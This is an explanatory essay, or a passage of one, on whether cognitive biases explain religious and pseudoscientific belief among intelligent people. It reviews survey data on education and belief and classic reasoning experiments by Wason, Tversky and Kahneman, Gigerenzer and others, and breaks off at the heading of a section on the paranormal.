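# Cognitive Biases as Explanations of Religious and Pseudoscientific Belief Among Intelligent People

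## The question, the beliefs and the terms

A cognitive bias is an error in judgment that most people make in the same direction. Psychologists have documented many such errors since the 1960s, and some researchers use them to explain why people believe in gods or trust remedies that work no better than a placebo. The beliefs of intelligent, well-educated people are the hardest to explain, since a lack of schooling or ability cannot be the whole reason for them.

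In July 2009 Barack Obama announced that he would nominate Francis Collins, a geneticist and an evangelical Christian who believes in miracles, to run the US National Institutes of Health. *Scientists and Belief* (Pew Research Center, 2009) reported that some scientists and commentators publicly questioned whether his faith should disqualify him. The Senate confirmed him unanimously. *Science and Religion Around the World* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Collins's book *The Language of God*, which argues that science and his Christianity are completely compatible, with *The God Delusion*, in which the biologist Richard Dawkins argues that belief in God is irrational.

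Readers who side with Dawkins may find Collins puzzling, because he reasons well in his work yet holds a belief they think reasoning should have removed. Readers who side with Collins see no puzzle, and may wonder instead why so many of his colleagues disbelieve. Asking the question therefore assumes something about who is wrong. That assumption is easier to defend for homeopathy, whose remedies are often diluted until no molecule of the original substance remains and have not reliably beaten placebo in controlled trials. No such trial can test whether God exists, so the two beliefs need separate treatment, even where the same bias is used to explain both.

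### Four questions about a belief

Explanations of belief tend to treat four questions as one: why an idea occurs to people, why a given person accepts it, why that person keeps believing it, and why it spreads.

Suppose a woman with a cold takes homeopathic pellets and feels well three days later. The idea that the pellets worked occurs to her because she recovered after taking them, though most colds pass anyway. She may accept it because a pharmacist sold her the pellets and her sister swears by them. She keeps believing it because, in later winters, she remembers the colds that cleared up quickly and forgets the ones that dragged on. The idea spreads because people who recover recommend the pellets, while people who stay ill seldom mention them. Institutions can also encourage the belief. Blancke and De Smedt (2013), in *Evolved to be irrational?*, mention that the Belgian health system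 refunded homeopathy. Only part of this story involves a bias, since trusting a pharmacist is hardly an error of reasoning.

For religion, the answers differ even more. A readiness to suspect an unseen being behind events might explain why the idea of spirits occurs in so many societies. It cannot explain why one child grows up Muslim in Cairo and another Catholic in Manila, because both children have it. Upbringing explains that difference well, but not how anyone first came to think of a god. Some disagreements among researchers are similar, in that two accounts seem to compete but answer different questions. Whether the belief is true is a separate question.

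### Heuristics, biases and two ways of thinking

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick answer, often a good one, by ignoring some of the information. A traveller who picks a full restaurant over the empty one next door ignores the menu, prices and reviews, and usually eats well. The shortcut fails when the crowd is a coach party, and since most travellers use the same shortcut, they make the same mistake. This shared error is a bias. Random errors cancel out when we average over many people, but a bias remains, just as a scale that reads two kilos heavy gives a wrong average however many people step on it.

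Blancke and De Smedt reason that natural selection favoured minds that responded quickly and well enough to practical problems, with some loss of accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that many supposed errors appear only because experimenters judge people by an unsuitable standard. Blancke and De Smedt accept much of this, but hold that shortcuts which worked well in ancestral conditions still mislead people when a problem is abstract or complicated.

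Many psychologists describe the mind as working in two ways. Intuition is fast, automatic and largely unconscious. Reflection is slower and mostly conscious, and it allows a person to check a first answer. In the usual version of this two-process theory, intuition produces an answer and reflection accepts it unless something prompts a check. A clever person can then go wrong by lacking the skill to find the mistake or by never looking for it, so the theory allows for intelligent people to hold mistaken beliefs. But it does not imply that intuitive beliefs are false or reflective ones true. People recognise faces correctly by intuition, and theologians have reached their doctrines by careful reflection.

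A pseudoscience is a set of claims that its adherents present as science although the evidence is missing or contradicts the claims. Blancke and De Smedt argue that pseudosciences imitate science because people trust it. People cannot check most claims themselves, so they defer to those whom others treat as competent. This is why many alternative therapies use scientific vocabulary and many proponents of creationism hold doctorates. Most religious belief is not pseudoscience, because believers do not present it as science. Creationism, as Blancke and De Smedt define it, is an exception, since its adherents claim there is scientific evidence that God intervenes in nature.

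### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The standard measure of reflective thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the economist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005 in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the respondent has to give the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10.

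The original test has two more items of this kind. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the respondent must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, but the tempting answer is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the respondent must work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting.

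Each correct answer earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 3. Someone who answers five cents, 100 minutes and 47 days scores 2. Neither ten cents nor thirty cents earns a point, but only ten cents suggests that the person followed intuition, so some researchers count the intuitive wrong answers separately. Only about half of the students Frederick tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology answered all three correctly. The score reflects more than the habit of checking, since the items also require some arithmetic and the bat-and-ball problem is so famous that many people already know the answer. The test matters for religion because psychologists reported from 2012 on that high scorers believe in God somewhat less often.

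### How large is a small effect?

Most findings in this field come as one of two numbers. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two things follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship and 1 or −1 means that one thing predicts the other exactly. A negative *r* means that one falls as the other rises. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%.

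The effect size *d* is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical individual is from the average. Intelligence tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so two groups whose averages differ by three points have a *d* of 0.2. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a rough convention that treats an *r* of 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large, and a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

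### Religion and schooling

In the United States, the answer depends on the definition of religion. Pew Research Center's *In America, Does More Education Equal Less Religion?* (2017) uses a 2014 survey of more than 35,000 adults. The figures are percentages of each group.

| Measure | High school or less | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist or agnostic | 4 | 11 |
| Religion "very important" in their lives | 58 | 46 |
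| Identify with some religion | 78 | 75 |
| Attend services weekly | 37 | 36 |
| Christians only: attend weekly | 46 | 52 |
| Christians only: high overall commitment | 71 | 70 |
| People with no religion only: certain that God exists | 36 | 15 |

Certainty about God declines with education. Pew Research Center's *Belief in God by educational group* reports that, in the same survey, 66% of people with a high school education or less were absolutely certain that God exists, compared with 57% of those whose education ended with college and 52% of those with a postgraduate degree. Attendance at religious services hardly changes with education, and among Christians it rises. The figures for Christians do not prove that a degree leaves faith unchanged, because graduates who lose their faith may stop calling themselves Christian, and those who still do may be the more committed ones. A survey taken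 at one time cannot distinguish this from university education having no effect.

Newer data show the same split between believing and belonging, with belonging tilted a little further towards the educated. Ryan Burge, a political scientist and Baptist pastor, works with the Cooperative Election Study, a very large American survey. His Religion Unplugged article *Does Education Have the Same Impact on Church Attendance* reports that 23% of people with a high school diploma attended church weekly in the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, against 30% of those with graduate study. His *Are The Most Educated Really The Least Religious?* puts the share with no religion at 39% among people who did not finish high school and 31% among those who had taken graduate courses. Yet educated people are less likely to be certain that God exists. Baptist Standard's *Does education cure people of faith?* gives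 the share who are certain as 56% among people with at most a high school education and 38% among those with graduate degrees.

Pew's own survey had shown that graduates were slightly more likely to have no religion. That category causes some of the confusion because it mixes people who have rejected religion with people who have drifted out of it. Tevington (2026), in *Which U.S. religious groups are most highly educated?*, separates them, using Pew's survey of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024. Of all adults, 35% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 53% of agnostics, 48% of atheists and 29% of people who described their religion as "nothing in particular". Religious groups also differ widely, from 70% among Hindus and 65% among Jews to 24% in the historically Black Protestant churches. Degrees are therefore more common than average among atheists and agnostics, and also among members of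 several religions, for reasons that must include migration, income and history as well as any effect of education itself.

Internationally, belief in God varies far more with country than with education. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in belief in God* (Aglozo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, most of whom answered in 2023. Belief in God, gods or spiritual forces was highest among the least educated, at 91%. But it ranged from practically everyone in Egypt and 98% in Kenya to 73% in the United States, 54% in the United Kingdom, 44% in Sweden and 20% in Japan. How well people reason is not a plausible explanation for a gap of nearly 80 points between Egypt and Japan. The researchers warn that translation and differences in how people understood the question may account for part of the variation between countries. They also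 counted people who were unsure as non-believers.

### Scientists

Scientists are a sharper test because their job is to check claims. When Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2009, 33% believed in God and another 18% in a universal spirit or higher power. The figures for the public were 83% and 12%. Pew acknowledges that the association's members may not represent all American scientists, but the result agrees with older polls. The psychologist James Leuba found in 1914 that 42% of about 1,000 American scientists believed in a personal God, and when the historian Edward Larson repeated the questions in 1996, he got 40%.

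Part of the gap may have arisen before these people became scientists. The sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund surveyed 1,646 academics at 21 elite American universities and found them less religious than the public. According to *Scientists May Not Be Very Religious* (2007), she attributed this largely to factors other than studying science. She and her colleagues later surveyed biologists and physicists in eight countries and regions, and 9,422 responded. *A Global Lab* (Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share of scientists with a religious affiliation is 27 percentage points below the public's in the United States, but that the two shares are only three points apart in India and Hong Kong. France was the only place surveyed where a majority of scientists were atheists.

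In some places, scientists are more religious than the public by some measures. Ecklund and colleagues report that 79% of Indian scientists identify as Hindu, against 72% of the Indian public. Rice University's *First worldwide survey of religion and science* reports that 54% of scientists in Taiwan called themselves religious, against 44% of the general population, although Taiwanese scientists are less likely than the public to belong to a particular religion. If scientific training by itself eroded religious belief, we would expect the gap between scientists and the public to be much the same in India as in the United States.

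### Intelligence

The evidence on intelligence is more consistent. In a 2013 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results, Miron Zuckerman, Jordan Silberman and Judith Hall combined 63 studies from eight decades and found a "reliable negative relation" between intelligence and religiosity, as The Conversation's *Does it matter if atheists are smarter than believers?* reported. Other researchers challenged some of their conclusions, and Zuckerman, Li and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 83 studies in *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation*. The correlation between intelligence and religious belief was between −0.20 and −0.23, among college students and other people alike. They found no support for education as the explanation.

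By Cohen's convention, that correlation is between small and medium, and it corresponds to 4 or 5% of the variation in belief. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people chosen at random will also be the less religious about 56 or 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. Zuckerman told PsyPost, for *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship*, that the evidence for the link is very strong, but that the effect is small and predictions about individuals are fallible. A later meta-analysis, *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, confirms that most studies find a link in the same direction, though its strength varies considerably between them.

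The reason for the link is less clear. The 2013 paper offered three explanations, listed by ZME Science: intelligent people may conform less, they may think more analytically, or they may already get from intelligence some of what others get from religion, such as self-control and a sense of security. Only the second explanation attributes belief to unchecked intuition.

### Alternative medicine

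The National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, has repeatedly found that graduates use complementary medicine more than people who left school early. Homeopathy is a small part of this, with about 2% of American adults using it in 2012. So a degree goes with less certainty about God but more use of treatments outside conventional medicine. This is hard to reconcile with the view that religious certainty and the use of these treatments are the same failure to think.

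The comparison is loose, however. Insurance often does not cover such treatments, and graduates have more money to pay for them. The survey's category also includes practices with some evidence behind them, so a graduate who does yoga for a stiff back counts as a user of complementary medicine, just like one who takes a homeopathic remedy for an upset stomach.

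## 1960–1983: experiments in which educated people reasoned badly

Since 1960, psychologists have directly tested whether education protects people against errors of judgment. Before then, many of them assumed that adults, or at least trained ones, reason roughly as logic and statistics prescribe. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory of child development was influential, held that adolescents reach a stage when they can form hypotheses and check them systematically. On this view, mistakes come from tiredness, emotion or missing knowledge, and training should remove most of them. The experiments that undermined this view tested university students, research psychologists and doctors, who should have reasoned well if anybody did.

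### Wason's number rule

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment at University College London. The psychologist Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. Each student had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, Wason said only whether it fitted. Students were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

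Suppose a student suspects that the rule is "numbers go up in twos". She tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and is told each time that the set fits. Her confidence grows, but all three sets also fit "any increasing numbers", so she still cannot know which rule is right. If she tried 1, 2, 3 and was told that it fits, she would know that "up in twos" is wrong.

Only six of the 29 announced the correct rule at their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. On average, the six had tried eight sets before announcing a rule, including many that did not fit the rule they had in mind, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four.

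Wason suggested that students used to number puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit. That might explain the thirteen who announced one wrong rule, ten of whom got the answer at their next announcement. It does not explain the nine who announced another wrong rule after learning that a plausible one could be wrong. One 19-year-old proposed "adding two", then "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", then the same rule in different words, and gave up after 45 minutes. Wason compared this to magic, where people can always blame a failed spell on mispronunciation.

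Psychologists often cite the task as evidence that people look only for confirmation. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit is usually sensible. The strategy fails here because the true rule is broader than the one students have in mind. If the rule had been "even numbers going up in twos", the student who tried 1, 3, 5 would have discovered her mistake at once. The students also had no stake in their guesses, so the task is weak evidence of my-side bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes.

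Wason followed it with a puzzle about cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the subject must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. People tend to choose A alone, or A and 4, though nothing behind the 4 can break it. More than 90% of Wason's subjects chose wrongly, according to Nautilus.

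### Researchers and small samples

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put statistical questions to people who used statistics for a living, and so had the practice that students might lack. They handed out a questionnaire at meetings of the American Psychological Association and the Mathematical Psychology Group. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Respondents had to estimate how likely it was that ten more subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result.

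The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only nine of the 84 respondents gave anything between 40% and 60%. The first result had a test score of 2.23. If the effect is really as large as it first appeared, the expected score for a group half the size is 2.23 divided by the square root of two, or about 1.58. The second group needs 1.645 on the more lenient test in the question, so its chance of reaching that score is just below one half.

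Another question described a doctoral student whose striking result in 40 animals was weaker and no longer statistically significant in 20 new ones. The most common advice, given by 30 of the 77 who answered, was to look for an explanation of the difference. But chance could easily have produced a difference that large, so there was probably nothing to explain. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. Anyone who judges a remedy by its effect on two or three colds makes the same assumption.

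### Three shortcuts

Tversky and Kahneman then proposed a general explanation. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes three heuristics that people use to judge probabilities and quantities.

Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. People told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail may think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer because he sounds like a librarian, but they should also consider that there are many more farmers. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people use such proportions by giving them short descriptions of individuals supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some subjects heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, others that 30 were. Both groups gave practically the same estimates of how likely each person was to be an engineer. They used the proportions when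 they had no description, but even a description with no relevant information led them to answer 50%.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have *r* as their third letter than begin with *r*, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letter.

Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting too little. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in a group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

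Tversky and Kahneman stressed that these errors did not come from wishful thinking. People who guess that Steve is a librarian have no reason to want him to be one. If Tversky and Kahneman were right, an intelligent person can reach a false conclusion without wanting it to be true. This matters because critics of religion and of alternative medicine often assume that believers believe what they want to be true.

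### The medical test

Ignoring how common a disease is can do harm. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School for the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing else is known about them. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that 5% of healthy people test positive. The most common answer, from 27 of the 60, was 95%. Eleven gave the correct answer of about 2%.

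Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the result. The vertical bar means "given":

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) ÷ [P(positive | disease) × P(disease) + P(positive | healthy) × P(healthy)]

The question does not state how often the test detects the disease, so assume that it always does. Then P(positive | disease) is 1, P(disease) is 0.001, P(positive | healthy) is 0.05 and P(healthy) is 0.999:

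(1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095 ≈ 0.02

If the test missed some cases, the chance would be lower still. The wrong answer of 95% comes from reading "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy". It would be nearly correct if half the people tested had the disease. The chance that a positive result is correct therefore depends on how common the disease is in the group tested. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a German calculation for a rapid Covid test, in which 2% of positive results were correct when five people in 10,000 were infected and 82% were correct when one in ten was.

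Doctors have not improved much since 1978. In 2014, Arjun Manrai and colleagues put the question to 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 answered correctly (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*). The most common answer was again 95%, given by 27 people (Greenspun, 2015, *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*). In a much larger survey, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues removed the ambiguity about missed cases by telling 553 American primary care practitioners that the test detects every case, and the median answer was still 95% (2021, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*).

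Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners about realistic patients. For a 45-year-old woman with no special risk factors and a positive mammogram, the median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, whereas the evidence supports 3 to 9%. Much of that error came from overestimating her risk before the test, which practitioners put at 5% when it was about 0.2 or 0.3%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency in a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

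Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems, with all the figures in percentages, to 30 German physicians and 56 psychology and medical students. Between 57% and 93% of the physicians got each problem wrong, and overall they did not do significantly better than the students. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test did somewhat better (*r* = 0.21). Senior doctors also did somewhat better than residents, though there were only 11 residents.

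### Linda

The most famous of these problems appeared in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

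Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if five out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five are feminist bank tellers. The longer description can therefore never be more probable than the shorter one, but most people judge it more probable because it sounds more like Linda. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and tried many ways to eliminate it.

| Respondents | Task | Share making the error |
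|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| 88 undergraduates with no statistics | Rank eight statements about Linda | 89% |
| 53 graduate and medical students with some statistics | Rank the same eight statements | 90% |
| 32 doctoral students in decision science | Rank the same eight statements | 85% |
| 119 undergraduates | Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
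| 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 36% |
| 60 undergraduates | Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |

The decision scientists had taken advanced courses in probability, but they did no better than beginners when the two statements appeared among six others. Training did help the 64 graduate students, whose task made the relation between the statements easier to see, though more than a third of this highly trained group still made the error. Statistical education can therefore prevent the error, but people have to notice that the rule applies.

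Tversky and Kahneman considered that people might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", so they changed the statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". With this wording, 57% of respondents still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. They also showed students the correct argument alongside an argument from resemblance, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

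Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists medical cases, such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one, such as partial paralysis with shortness of breath, as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The questionnaire made clear that a patient could have other symptoms as well, and 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked said they had understood this.

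### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that much of this error comes from the way the problems are written. The medical question becomes much easier when it is stated in what he calls natural frequencies, which are simple counts of cases. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 also test positive. Few people need Bayes' rule to see that only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive has the disease.

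Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all*, tested several versions of the Harvard problem. Twelve percent of the Stanford students who read the original version answered correctly, compared with 76% when the problem was stated in counts and 92% when students also filled in a diagram of the cases. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* gives doctors' success rate as 10% when the figures are conditional probabilities, and Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer raised it to 46% in 1998 by using natural frequencies.

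Gigerenzer argues that people learned to judge risk by meeting cases one after another, long before anybody calculated a percentage. Cosmides and Tooby add that natural selection built minds that handle counts. Gigerenzer (1991) also raised a philosophical objection to the Linda problem. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, and Linda is one person. If they are right, no probability applies to her case, so people cannot have misjudged it. Also, in ordinary speech "probable" can mean "plausible", in which case choosing the feminist bank teller is a reasonable answer to a different question.

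Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, pointing out that they had reported the effect of counts themselves. In their 1983 paper, 65% of respondents made the conjunction error when estimating percentages of men who had had heart attacks, but only 25% did when asked "how many of the 100". However, they denied that counts abolish the error. The same paper contains a task that used only counts, in which students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", or have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* goes through the 1996 exchange claim by claim.

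The objection about the word "probable" also faces a difficulty, because students made a similar error in another 1983 experiment that did not use the word "probability". They could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colours that might turn up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does, but it contains more green and so seems more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

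Researchers still dispute why counts help. On the nested-sets account, which Hefter and colleagues describe, counts make it easy to see that one group lies inside another, and people need no special ability to handle frequencies. Hefter and colleagues also note that the benefit depends on how comfortable people are with numbers, and that test manuals usually give percentages. Gigerenzer's evidence refutes the idea that educated people are incapable of this kind of reasoning, but not the finding that they often fail when nobody has laid out the cases for them. Most people encounter the evidence for a remedy without that help.

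### Which effects have held up

Many famous findings in psychology failed to replicate in the 2010s, but the classic reasoning errors have mostly replicated better. The medical test problem is the most robust of those described here. Doctors made the same mistake on it in 1978, 2014, 2021 and 2026.

Anchoring has also replicated well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest. But their anchors carried some information, such as the statement that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco. In a larger 2018 project by many of the same researchers, a number that appeared only in passing had almost no effect on people's estimates. The wheel of fortune experiment falls between these cases, because subjects knew the number was random but had to compare it with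 the true value.

Chandrashekar, Feldman and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered study with 1,032 people, using counts, and found the conjunction fallacy for Linda but not for a second character called James. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that people made fewer errors when they had a small financial incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem in groups of two or three.

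The best recent evidence on small samples comes from *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017). Participants were paid for accurate answers about coin flips, but they still overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails. They also underestimated how close large samples would come to an even split.

The letter example for availability has held up worst. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested judgments about a range of letters and did not find the pattern that availability predicts. The heuristic has other evidence behind it, so this result counts more against the example, which is a poor choice for a textbook.

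### Slips and convictions

None of these experiments measured belief in God or homeopathy, and the errors subjects made differ from such beliefs in how people react to correction. Tversky and Kahneman talked to many of their subjects afterwards, and most of those without statistical training did not defend their answers about Linda. One who accepted the conjunction rule said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." In a discussion with 24 physicians who had made the conjunction error, most seemed surprised and dismayed. Some subjects were harder to correct. One of Wason's subjects was unhappy with the cards he had chosen but would have chosen them again, and the physicians in Hefter's study were often sure of their wrong answers. Still, nobody's way of life depended on the answer, and the experimenter could quickly settle the matter.

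The reasoning errors that Wason and Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiments might explain how someone first came to a religious or pseudoscientific belief, but they cannot explain why the belief survives objections. A devout Catholic has usually heard the objections to her faith many times, and no experimenter can tell her the correct answer, as one could in a reasoning task. Someone who has relied on homeopathy for 20 years may know that clinical trials don't support it. Psychologists needed separate experiments to study belief perseverance, which is keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been shown to be false, and they began running them in the 1970s.

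## From 1975: why beliefs survive evidence against them

Psychologists often deceive people during an experiment and explain the deception afterwards in a debriefing. They used to assume that debriefing restored people's original beliefs. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested that assumption on 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female.

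Students tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and researchers told each student that she had done well or badly. The researchers had chosen this feedback at random, and they later told the students so. According to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, the students understood and accepted this. Yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

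In the second experiment, other students watched the task and overheard the debriefing. They also kept their first impression of the student they had watched, although their own pride was not at stake. A longer debriefing, in which the researchers described belief perseverance, generally removed the mistaken views that students who did the task had of themselves.

### Reasons that outlive the evidence

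Anderson and colleagues suspected that people hold on to a discredited belief because they have already explained it to themselves. A student who hears that she is good at spotting genuine notes may recall that friends confide in her, and that can still seem like a reason to believe it after she learns that the score was invented.

To test this, they gave 60 Stanford students two short case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half the students the successful man took risks, and for the other half he was cautious. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers told all of these students, and half of the others, that the cases were invented. Every student then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. The figures below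 are the prediction for good firefighters minus the prediction for bad ones, in percentage points.

| What happened after the case histories | Students whose successful man took risks | Students whose successful man was cautious | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were invented | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Wrote an explanation, then told | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

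Telling students the truth about the two cases cut the gap by more than half among those who had not explained them, but by only a sixth among those who had. Each figure comes from just ten students, so the sizes are rough. The students' explanations were plausible whether or not the cases were real. Some described a brave man who enters a burning building while a timid colleague stands outside, and others described a careful man who weighs the danger before he acts.

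Anderson and colleagues did not think it was always unreasonable to keep a belief after the evidence for it had been discredited. An invented case may remind a student of a real consideration she had overlooked. But chance decided which case histories each student read, and the two groups ended with opposite beliefs, which cannot both be right. Similarly, a man who starts to believe in homeopathy after a friend's recovery may reason that a tiny dose prompts the body to heal itself. If he later learns that his friend was also taking antibiotics, he will still have that theory to support his belief.

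### One pair of studies, two conclusions

The students had no earlier opinion about firefighters. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied people with firm views on the death penalty. They surveyed 151 students and picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different places, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

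Students first read only a study's result and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read about its method, along with criticisms and replies, rated its quality from −8 to 8, and reported any change in their views again. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Either method could appear with either result, so a preference for one method does not explain the ratings. Psychologists call this tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with what one already thinks biased assimilation.

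The table shows how far students said they had moved, with plus signs for a move towards the death penalty.

| What they had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only, study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only, study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms, study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticisms, study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

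When students had read only a study's result, both sides reported shifting their views towards it. After they read the details and criticisms, each side reported shifting towards its original view, whichever study it had read. The extra information seems to have given people the means to dismiss evidence they disliked.

Later experiments examined how beliefs survive contrary evidence. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge) found the same bias on affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against opposing points, uncritically accepted those they agreed with, and read their own side's arguments when given the choice.

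### When suspicion is reasonable

Checking unwelcome evidence more strictly can be good reasoning. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist D. C. Miller obtained results that conflicted with the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had detected no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. Most physicists did not accept his results. In *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Griffin thinks such caution is appropriate when a theory already explains a great deal.

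Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that three in ten trials of remedies are so badly run that they come out favourable half the time, whatever the truth, and that the others always give the right answer. A new trial favours a remedy. For a reader who previously thought the remedy had a 2% chance of working, the chance that this trial is a bad one is:

P(bad trial | favourable) = (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.15 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 0.91

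For a reader who started at 90%, it is only 0.19. Both readers are reasoning correctly, though the sceptic suspects the trial and the believer trusts it. Both should also become more confident in the remedy, the sceptic going from 2% to about 10% and the believer from 90% to about 98%.

A strong starting point can justify distrusting a study, but in this example it cannot justify moving in the opposite direction. Such a move is reasonable only if the two readers also disagree about what the evidence means. For example, someone who thinks a company publishes a weak favourable trial only when it has nothing better might lose confidence on seeing one. A strong starting point also justifies distrust only if it rests on good evidence, and a reader whose 90% comes from three quick recoveries doesn't have that.

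### Hits, misses and the paranormal

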